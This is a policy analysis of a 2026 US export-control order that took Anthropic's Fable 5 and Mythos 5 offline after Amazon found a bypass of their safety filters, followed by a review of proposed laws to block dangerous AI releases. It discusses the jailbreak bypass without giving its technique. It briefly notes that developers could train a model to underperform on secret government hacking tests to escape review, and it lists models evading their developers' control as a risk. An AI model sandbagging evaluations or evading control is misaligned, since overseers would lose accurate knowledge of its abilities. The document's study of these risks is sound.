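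Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

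The second ground is much narrower than the order because it concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's letter required a licence for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to impose such a broad requirement.

A more basic problem is that using a model may not be an export at all. A Fable user gets answers but never receives the model's weights or source code. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export, and the opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

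Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that access to Fable eventually transfers the technology, because a foreign laboratory could put huge numbers of questions to Fable and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing Fable to ordinary software. An expert can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but giving that version to a foreign national in the United States still isn't a deemed export.

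The other reply is that some answers are controlled technology. If Fable wrote working attack code, the user would plainly have received it. Rozenshtein takes this argument seriously but points out that it covers only the dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop those answers. The legal question therefore depends partly on how serious Amazon's discovery was.

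Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was plausible, while the Harvard essay called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The government has a strong case for controlling the weights, but it has to abandon its long-standing position to control ordinary use.

Legion LegalTech, a startup with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. No court ruled on the government's claim of authority, so the government can make the same claim again. In November, BIS issued a general rule on remote access to advanced computing power, but Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes licence requirements for chips and the data centers that use them, not for the use of models.

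### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could have blocked internet addresses outside the United States, but a French student in Boston would still have had access. Many business customers had also built Claude into their own software. As Greenberg Traurig explains, a sales tool might automatically send a request to Fable on behalf of a foreign employee, and Anthropic would see only the customer's account.

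The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that such controls could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Anthropic shut the models down worldwide because it could not check its users' citizenship that evening. A company that had already verified citizenship could have obeyed the order and kept serving Americans. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If other developers do the same, the next order of this type might remove a model only from foreign users. That would be a poor way to limit cyberattacks, since an attack by a US citizen can do just as much damage, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit an American to open an account.

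The order was also too broad because it covered Mythos 5. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5. Mythos 5 deliberately had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic managed its risk by choosing which partners could use it. The bypass revealed little about whether those partners were trustworthy, but the order cut them off while they were using the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

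### What Anthropic knew and could do

The government and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays a similar account that an official gave Axios. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic's statement that evening acknowledged that officials had described a weakness to it, but didn't mention a request to withdraw the model. It is unclear how long Anthropic had to respond to any such request.

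In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. But he didn't explain why that risk made these restrictions necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of the weakness and no specific details in writing, so it had no written finding to test or rebut.

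The letter allowed Anthropic to apply for individual licences, which would have been little use for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic could also negotiate or sue, and it chose to negotiate. Officials outside Commerce had no guaranteed chance to object. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their approval for an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that those departments had not reviewed this letter (S&P Global, 2026).

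### How serious was the weakness?

Sacks said the bypass had made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic described it as a narrow trick that produced routine defensive work. Fable had mostly pointed out flaws in software, and in one case it had also written code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three less capable models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight of the other models it tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the bypass added almost no risk, because an attacker could have got the same help from models that stayed on sale.

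Anthropic's argument also depends on its decision to make Fable's filters block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Suppose that 10 of every 100 security requests are dangerous and the filters block 30, including all 10 of those. A trick that unblocks one of the 20 harmless requests has bypassed the filters but hasn't given an attacker anything useful. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery was a minor bypass of this kind. It distinguishes these from a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of attacks. Nobody had found one for Fable.

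The government could reasonably reply that how the filters failed matters more than what the model produced. Fable's underlying model is better at breaking into software than all but the most skilled people. If a simple change of wording gets a harmless request past the filters, more effort might get a dangerous one through. To settle this, testers would need to try to extend the technique to serious attacks. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but it is also the company with the most to gain from that conclusion.

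Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it doesn't give the date of the tests. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards before 12 June, the government's own experts may not have supported the order, though they could have considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong and still not strong enough for a model this capable.

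Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking the government to lift it. Their support strengthens Anthropic's claim that the work was routine, though many people in their profession want access to such tools. Some observers doubted the government's motives because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models.

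### The terms of the return

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 was probably easier to bring back because it had few customers and the government could approve them by name.

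Fable 5 had to wait until Anthropic trained a new filter. According to Anthropic, the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also wrongly blocks more requests during ordinary programming, and Fable passes these to a weaker model. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

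Anthropic announced four commitments to the government the same day:

- It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and let officials test the repairs.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

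It isn't public whether Lutnick made any of these a condition of lifting the controls. Some of them extended work that Anthropic was already doing with the government. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give other partners access to Mythos 5, but it still planned to "coordinate with the government" on which ones could use it. The government therefore kept some influence over the model's release.

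Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two. Such a scale could have given both sides something specific to argue about in June, though someone would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model offline.

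### A voluntary review with a classified threshold

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing models before release, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model in development was a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the first outside users.

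The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore not be covered. The order doesn't name CAISI, and gives Commerce only a consulting role on the framework. CAISI tests models under separate agreements with five companies, and has no statutory authority to delay or block a release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions.

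Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the government's access can last up to 30 days, down from 90 in a draft. The period ends when the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, although many accounts describe it as 30 days before public release. If officials received a model on 1 September, the developer could give it to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public later.

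Three days after the deadline, officials reviewed a draft of the framework in Washington with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. According to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), the White House had no plans to publish it. There is a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them and escape review. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who makes decisions and how a company can contest them. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

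Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable, so an auditor who found a model unsafe couldn't use it to stop the release. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

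### Did the reviews become a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step created a licence requirement, but after the Anthropic order every developer knew what could happen if it refused a request.

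The administration says participation is voluntary, and Section 3 of the June order rules out reading it as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". This describes the order accurately, but Lutnick's letter rested on different laws, which the order did not change. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. Kessler's bureau issues the letters, so his answer supports the think tank's argument better than any of the think tank's own evidence.

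OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, which includes GPT-5.6 Sol, is the clearest case of a review shaping another release. OpenAI had planned to open it to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, and the general release followed the next day, 13 days later than planned. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step, but it waited for the government's agreement before opening access to everyone, as a company would if it needed permission.

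The evidence from other releases is weaker. Google gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, but Forlini doesn't report any delay or change as a result. OpenAI attributed the September delay of GPT-6 Astra to its own Preparedness Framework. Both cases are consistent with ordinary voluntary testing, though a company might change its plans after a private conversation without disclosing it.

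"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but it is too strong a term for frontier models in general. A developer that skips the review breaks no law. It risks receiving a letter from BIS, which would then have to rely on an untested reading of export law.

In one respect, developers have less security than they would under a licensing system. A licence normally lets its holder go ahead unless something changes. If Reuters' source is right, the government approved Fable 5, then blocked it three days later. The new evidence from Amazon could justify the reversal, but a licensing law would usually specify what evidence is enough and how the company can respond to it.

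### Blocking a model without a law written for it

The strongest point in favour of the June order is its speed. If Amazon had found a way to unlock the model's full hacking ability, each extra day online could have exposed hospitals and banks to attack. Lutnick imposed the order with a single letter, without the comment period that the European Commission must normally allow. Anthropic's engineers had a stronger filter ready within 18 days, which would be a reasonable time to keep a model offline if the bypass were dangerous.

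But Lutnick could have acted just as fast over a minor bypass, because the procedure did not require him to show how serious this one was. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, objected that a model the government had reviewed and cleared went offline within 24 hours of a corporate complaint.

Lutnick also never published the level of risk he would accept. He withdrew the controls when the new filter stopped more than 99% of attempts with one technique. A developer whose filter stops 97% can't tell whether it risks a similar order, or whether the percentage mattered at all. GPT-5.5 could reproduce the results in Amazon's report and stayed on sale, so that ability alone wasn't enough to trigger an order. Anthropic warned that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer can prevent every such bypass.

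Negotiation restored access to Fable sooner than a lawsuit probably would have. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may serve companies better than going to court. That is sensible advice for a company whose product is offline, but if every company follows it, judges will never decide how far the government's power extends, and each developer will learn only the terms of its own settlement. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

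Export control may also be weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights. BIS's rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated. According to the Harvard essay, even Anthropic might plausibly invoke this exemption for Fable. A developer that had made its weights freely downloadable would have a stronger claim. A government would have to act before such a release to stop it, but the voluntary review gives it no legal right to see the model in advance.

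Anthropic complied with the order. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, it supported the government having the power to block models, provided that a statute set out a fair and open procedure based on technical evidence. By November it had drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

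## Proposals for a US power to block releases

Congress has never given a federal agency an explicit power to stop the release of a dangerous AI model. By December 2026, legislators, campaign groups and Anthropic had proposed one. Their proposals differed on how dangerous a model must be to be blocked, whose assessment should count, and whether an official or a judge should order the block.

Anthropic has proposed three versions of such a power. On 10 June, two days before the export-control order took Anthropic's models offline, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted binding regulation. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes and argued that a government should block or reverse a release if the model fails safety tests. He explained that Anthropic had earlier supported only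 disclosure laws because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and that Mythos Preview had removed much of that doubt. Anthropic (2026) accompanied the essay with a menu of options for legislators, its *Advanced AI Framework*. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. On 30 November, Amodei outlined five principles for a law that would go much further than the draft.

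The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Senate majority leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligent" AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed emergency orders, and the think tank Third Way has proposed mandatory vetting.

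| Proposal | What would justify a block | Who could impose it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of "significant risk" after safeguards | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | Published recommendations |
| Anthropic's October draft | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
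| Amodei's November outline | "Unacceptable risk", or high capability without the required safeguards | An agency, through an administrative process | Outline in an essay |
| FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model | The government | Introduced in the House; Trahan is revising it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Nothing further: the bill itself bans superintelligence and pauses other advanced development | Congress, by statute | Introduced in September |

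Democrats won the House in the midterm elections and take control in January. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as the leading bill in the House. Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump could also veto a bill that passes. He has dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

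### How dangerous the model must be

Anthropic's October draft sets the narrowest test. Under it, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures but covers any "foreseeable and material" risk, which need not be imminent.

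"Imminent" normally means about to happen. Suppose a model with weak biology safeguards adds 1% a year to the chance of a mass poisoning. The added chance in any one week is about 0.02%, so a judge who asked each week whether an attack was about to happen would answer no every time for ten years, even though the total added chance over that period is nearly 10%. Waiting for firmer evidence may not help, because a novice needs weeks or months to make a pathogen. By the time the police find the laboratory, the novice has already used the model, and switching it off achieves little.

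A government lawyer could argue that "imminent" describes the risk rather than the attack. If a company plans to release the model on Monday, the extra 1% annual risk begins on Monday and is therefore imminent. But on that reading the word would hardly limit the government, which can't be what Anthropic intended. Congress could settle this by defining the word. The problem is smaller for cyberattacks, because criminals could use a capable model to attack a hospital within hours of its release.

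Anthropic's June framework had a broader test than its October draft bill. It would let an agency act on a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", without requiring that the harm be imminent. It also covered automated research that could accelerate biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks, which is not among the draft's three sources of harm. In November, Anthropic reported that it had met its own threshold for automated research. Under the draft bill, that would not have been a reason to block a release.

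Amodei's November outline is broader still. It would let the government block a release, or a company's internal training and use of a model, if the risk to the public is "unacceptable". Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide which AI models reach the market* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, points out that he doesn't define the word. An official who disliked a company could call its risk unacceptable and leave the company to prove otherwise. The article adds that the Trump administration has already made "arbitrary, secretive judgment calls" against Anthropic, which makes it odd for the company's chief executive to want officials to have more power.

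Amodei responds that the law should set out a clear administrative process. Officials would then have to give reasons, but developers still wouldn't know in advance how much risk is too much. His fifth principle comes closer to defining that limit. A qualified agency (he suggests CAISI) would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could then block any model that crossed a threshold without those safeguards, whether or not the danger was imminent, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarizes the plan.

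This approach borrows the method that most companies use in their own policies, but has the agency choose the thresholds. Testing a model's capabilities is easier than judging whether a risk is "imminent" or "unacceptable". A company would also know before training a model what protections it had to build. However, the agency would have to keep its thresholds current. If it set them for the models of 2026 and then took two years to revise them, every new model might cross them, and the required safeguards might be the wrong ones.

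The objection to "imminent" is harder to answer, though neither objection to the wording is decisive. A legislature can restrain an agency that has a broad trigger by setting rules for its evidence, its procedure or the length of its orders, but no procedure can help if the trigger prevents the agency from acting until it is too late.

### Whose evidence counts

Under the June framework, developers would test their own models and publish the results. Each would also have to hire a qualified outside evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main conclusions.

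An agency would read all these documents and could act if it found any of four violations:

- The developer didn't complete and publish the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards working.

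The last of these sets a limit on residual risk, and the others make sure that somebody competent has measured it. If a developer skips the evaluation, the agency can act without proving that the model is dangerous. But if the evaluator does the work and the limits of the science leave the result uncertain, the agency probably can't act, because nobody has found a significant risk.

Anthropic also offers legislators an optional restriction that it calls "cabined discretion", under which the agency may act only on the four violations and never on its own assessment of risk. This would stop an official from overruling a careful evaluator for political reasons, but it would also stop CAISI's scientists from acting on a danger that the evaluator missed. The scientists could challenge the evaluator's qualifications or access, but that would be difficult if the evaluator was competent and had made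 a mistake. The agency also could not act on a warning from another company, like the Amazon report that led to the June order, until an evaluator confirmed it.

The restriction would weaken if government scientists took over the evaluations, which the framework describes as the ideal, because their findings would then count as the independent evaluation. To preserve the restriction, a legislature would have to separate the officials who test models from those who issue orders.

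Because so much depends on the evaluator, it matters who chooses and pays it. The framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, and that the industry could pay them from a common fund. The October draft would let a company pay its evaluator directly as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models*. That rule prevents an outright bribe, but an evaluator could still worry about losing next year's contract if its report is harsh, a worry that random assignment would remove.

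The fourth violation also gives a developer a reason to be careful about how it describes risks. A developer that calls a risk "significant" in its own report has supplied the evidence for a block, while one that has the same test results but writes "moderate" may avoid a block unless its evaluator publicly disagrees.

Amodei's November outline would put evaluators inside the companies, with access like that of an employee, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. They could come from the government or from private organizations it licenses. Evaluators who see a company's daily work are harder to mislead than those who read its report twice a year. The public may still not see their findings. After assessing Anthropic's use of AI in research, METR wrote on 5 November that the company had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as Reason notes. An agency with the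 full version could act on such evidence, but outsiders couldn't judge whether its decision was right.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that regulating models case by case will fail, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. They say neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies might carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for any proposal that treats a favourable report as permission, but less serious for a power that only adds ways to stop a model, because an evaluator that finds one real danger is useful even if it misses others.

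### An agency's order or a judge's

Under the October draft, Commerce Department officials who believed that a model posed an imminent risk would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend it. No other federal agency or officer could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Commerce Secretary acted alone in sending the letter that took Fable 5 offline within hours, so the draft would apparently rule out a repeat, unless the government kept its separate powers under export-control law.

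Requiring a court order protects developers from a biased official, and the judge publishes reasons that other developers can learn from. But a judge takes longer than an agency, and the model usually stays on sale until the judge rules, which puts the public at risk if the agency was right. An agency order takes the model offline while the developer contests it, so the developer loses revenue even if the agency was wrong.

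Suppose, for illustration, that the court needs 20 days to rule and the model earns $10 million a day, so shutting it down during that time would cost $200 million. The agency believes the model adds 1% a year to the chance of a catastrophe, or about 0.055% over the 20 days. If the catastrophe would cost $10 billion, the expected loss from waiting is about $5.5 million, and it makes sense to let the judge decide first. If it would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $550 million, and the agency should act at once. The argument for letting the agency act immediately is therefore strongest for the worst harms, and weak for harms near the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's draft.

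As a compromise, the June framework would let the agency impose a provisional order in cases of imminent catastrophic risk. The order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A legislature could instead require courts to hear such lawsuits quickly. The emergency orders that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants would also allow fast action. A provisional order limits the damage from a mistake to perhaps two weeks of lost sales, provided that the law also stops the agency from issuing another when the first expires.

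Amodei wrote in November of an administrative process, which suggests that the agency would decide and the company could then challenge the decision in court. The European Commission's powers work in roughly the same way. The proposal is a large change from the draft bill that his company had been promoting six weeks earlier.

The choice also affects how much the government has to prove. In an ordinary civil lawsuit, the party that sues must show that its claim is more likely true than not. In the earlier example, a developer thought there was a 20% chance that somebody would find a trick to defeat most of its safeguards, and that chance put the average risk over the limit. A judge who asked whether such a trick probably exists would say no, and the model would stay on sale. An agency could adopt a rule that uses the average risk. Congress could also tell judges to use it, for example by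 asking them whether the expected harm is too high instead of whether a particular flaw exists.

### When the review runs late

A law that requires a review before release must specify what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. The framework *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would allow the release in that case, and it wouldn't let the evaluator block a model even after a timely review. The government therefore couldn't hold back a model by doing nothing, and a company could plan its launch.

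Allowing release when the agency misses its deadline is a problem if the agency is short of staff. If it can review two models a month and developers submit five, three are released unexamined. If developers had to wait for approval instead, the queue would grow by three models every month until companies gave up or the agency cut corners. Third Way's mandatory vetting would need one of these defaults. Allowing release by default also rewards developers for sending documents late, though a law can address this by starting the clock only when the file is complete.

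Under the Sanders–Casar bill, developers would bear all the risk of delay. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and would pause other advanced development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. If Congress or the regulators took five years to write the rules, the pause would last five years. Sanders defends this by saying that a driver approaching a cliff should brake, not merely ease off. The comparison works only if everyone can see that the danger is there. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states getting ahead applies to this bill too.

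The June framework doesn't make developers wait for permission to release a model, and neither does the October draft, according to public accounts. If the agency or the court is slow, the model stays available. However, the June framework treats a missing evaluation as a violation, so a company can't gain by not hiring an evaluator.

Amodei's outline adds a delay that doesn't depend on a finding of danger. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the period, and safety work would probably be exempt. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* contrasts this with the longer period he recommends for everyone.

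The company could sell the model to the public on the first day, so the plan wouldn't block releases. It is meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow, but it would also give evaluators two or three months to study a model before the company builds on it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waiting periods were still "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

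### The order and how it ends

The June framework offers three remedies. An agency could seek fines from a developer that deploys a model without adequately reducing its risks. It could prohibit the developer from deploying more models until the violations are corrected. In extreme cases, it could make the developer restrict access to a model already in use.

Read literally, none of these prevents the public release of the first dangerous model. The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", and a developer doesn't have to publish its test results until it releases a model. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be almost six months old. For example, a company could launch a model in March and receive an alarming evaluation in May. The agency could then restrict the model or hold back its successor, but people would already have had two months to use it. That delay might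 be tolerable for a model that the company runs on its own servers, but it would be far too long for one with open weights.

Amodei's essays describe a stronger power. In June he wanted testing before release, and in November he added that companies should complete risk assessments before training a new frontier model or using it internally. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo de la IA de vanguardia* likewise describes a plan that would let regulators block training as well as deployment. An agency with that power could act while a model was still in the laboratory, which is when it might first escape its developer's control.

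A block under the June framework would have no fixed length. If the violation was a missing document, the developer could end the block within days by publishing it. If the evaluator found a significant risk, the developer would have to improve its safeguards and obtain a better evaluation. The evaluator couldn't order a block, but would in effect decide when one ended. Under the October draft, a developer that had repaired its model could ask the judge to lift the suspension, as companies can with other court orders.

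The framework proposes fast appeals to the courts and a rule of equal treatment. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and couldn't favour or punish a developer for reasons unrelated to safety. Such a rule would have helped Anthropic in June, when it claimed that models still on sale could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

However, equal treatment means that if the agency has left one dangerous model on sale, every company with a similar model can demand the same leniency. Companies would then have a legal basis for the marginal risk argument, that their model adds little risk beyond those already available. The agency could respond by acting against all the models at once, but it would then need evidence on several models in the time it had planned to spend on one.

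### One adverse report under three designs

Suppose an evaluator studies a model that a company released last week. The evaluator estimates that, with all the safeguards working, the model has a 1% chance per year of enabling a biological attack with more than 50 casualties. The company estimates 0.1% and refuses to withdraw the model.

Under the October draft, the evaluator must decide whether it has found an "imminent enumerated risk". If it decides that a 1% yearly chance isn't imminent, it has no duty to alert the Commerce Department, and the model stays on sale. If it decides that the risk is imminent, it must report it within 72 hours. Officials must then persuade the judge that the risk is both real and imminent, while the company's experts testify to the lower figure. The judge suspends the model if the officials succeed, but if they fail, no other federal agency may step in.

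Under the June framework with its optional limits, the evaluator disagrees with the company and calls the risk significant in a published review. This is the fourth violation, and the agency can sue over it without showing that an attack is imminent. It can ask the court for a fine, a ban on the company's next model and, if it can show that the case is extreme, restrictions on the current one. But to get an immediate provisional order, it would again have to show that the risk was imminent.

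Under Amodei's November outline, the agency could examine the risk before release, because the law would require testing by then. It would decide for itself whether a 1% risk is unacceptable and would give the company a chance to respond. If the model had crossed a capability threshold that required safeguards, the agency would only have to check whether they were in place, without having to choose between 1% and 0.1%.

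*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would give the same report less force, because the evaluator couldn't stop the release, and the release could go ahead if the government decided late.

The ranking of the designs changes if the evaluator makes the mistake. Suppose it reports a 0.1% risk, but CAISI's own tests indicate 1%. The June framework with cabined discretion is then the weakest of Anthropic's three versions, because the agency may not rely on its own assessment. The October draft would apparently let Commerce take its own conclusion to the judge if it could show that the risk was imminent. Under the November outline, the agency could simply act on its own assessment.

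### What happens to state laws

A federal law could also weaken existing rules. The October draft would override state requirements on public risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of the new laws in California, New York and Illinois. If it passed, the compulsory audits due to begin in Illinois in 2028 might never happen.

Yeni Şafak finds this at odds with Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Anthropic's draft is not a strong federal law by the standard in its June framework, under which a federal law should displace state rules only if it meets or exceeds the framework's strongest measures. The draft falls short because it requires an imminent risk, goes through a judge in every case and leaves out automated research.

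The FRONTIER Act would originally have similarly barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in the same three areas. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Amodei endorsed the same principle 11 days later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him, and would let a federal law displace state rules only on the specific matters it covers.

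If federal law sets only a floor, someone has to decide whether a state's law protects more than the federal one. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is clearly stricter than the 15-day deadline in Anthropic's framework. It is harder to compare a state law that requires an annual audit with a federal law that requires a risk report every six months and an outside review of it. Developers would probably ask the courts to decide, and might not know for years which rules applied to them.

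### Companies writing their own rules

Much of the hostility to Anthropic's proposals comes from Anthropic having written them. In September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that the company calling for a slower race was then winning it. The leaked draft of Anthropic's AI bill caused a backlash that put the company "on the defensive", according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

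The October draft would clearly help Anthropic in three ways. It would protect the company from another overnight order like the one it received in June, reduce the number of state laws it must obey, and let it keep paying its own evaluators. The draft would also place duties on Anthropic that no current federal law imposes. An Anthropic spokesperson called the policies "sensible" and said that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. That second claim was only partly true, because the bill differs from the framework in its trigger, the risks it covers and its treatment of state laws.

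Another complaint is that the rules would burden smaller competitors. A critic quoted by Hot Air objects that the draft defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, when the leading models now use about 10^27. A threshold at 1% of the current frontier would cover many models that nobody considers dangerous. But the June framework exempts any company with annual AI revenue of $500 million or less, unless its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. If the draft keeps that exemption, it would affect few start-ups. Hot Air also argues that the people qualified to evaluate frontier models mostly come from a movement with close ties to Anthropic. Financial disclosure wouldn't fully remove that concern, which is one reason to prefer government evaluators.

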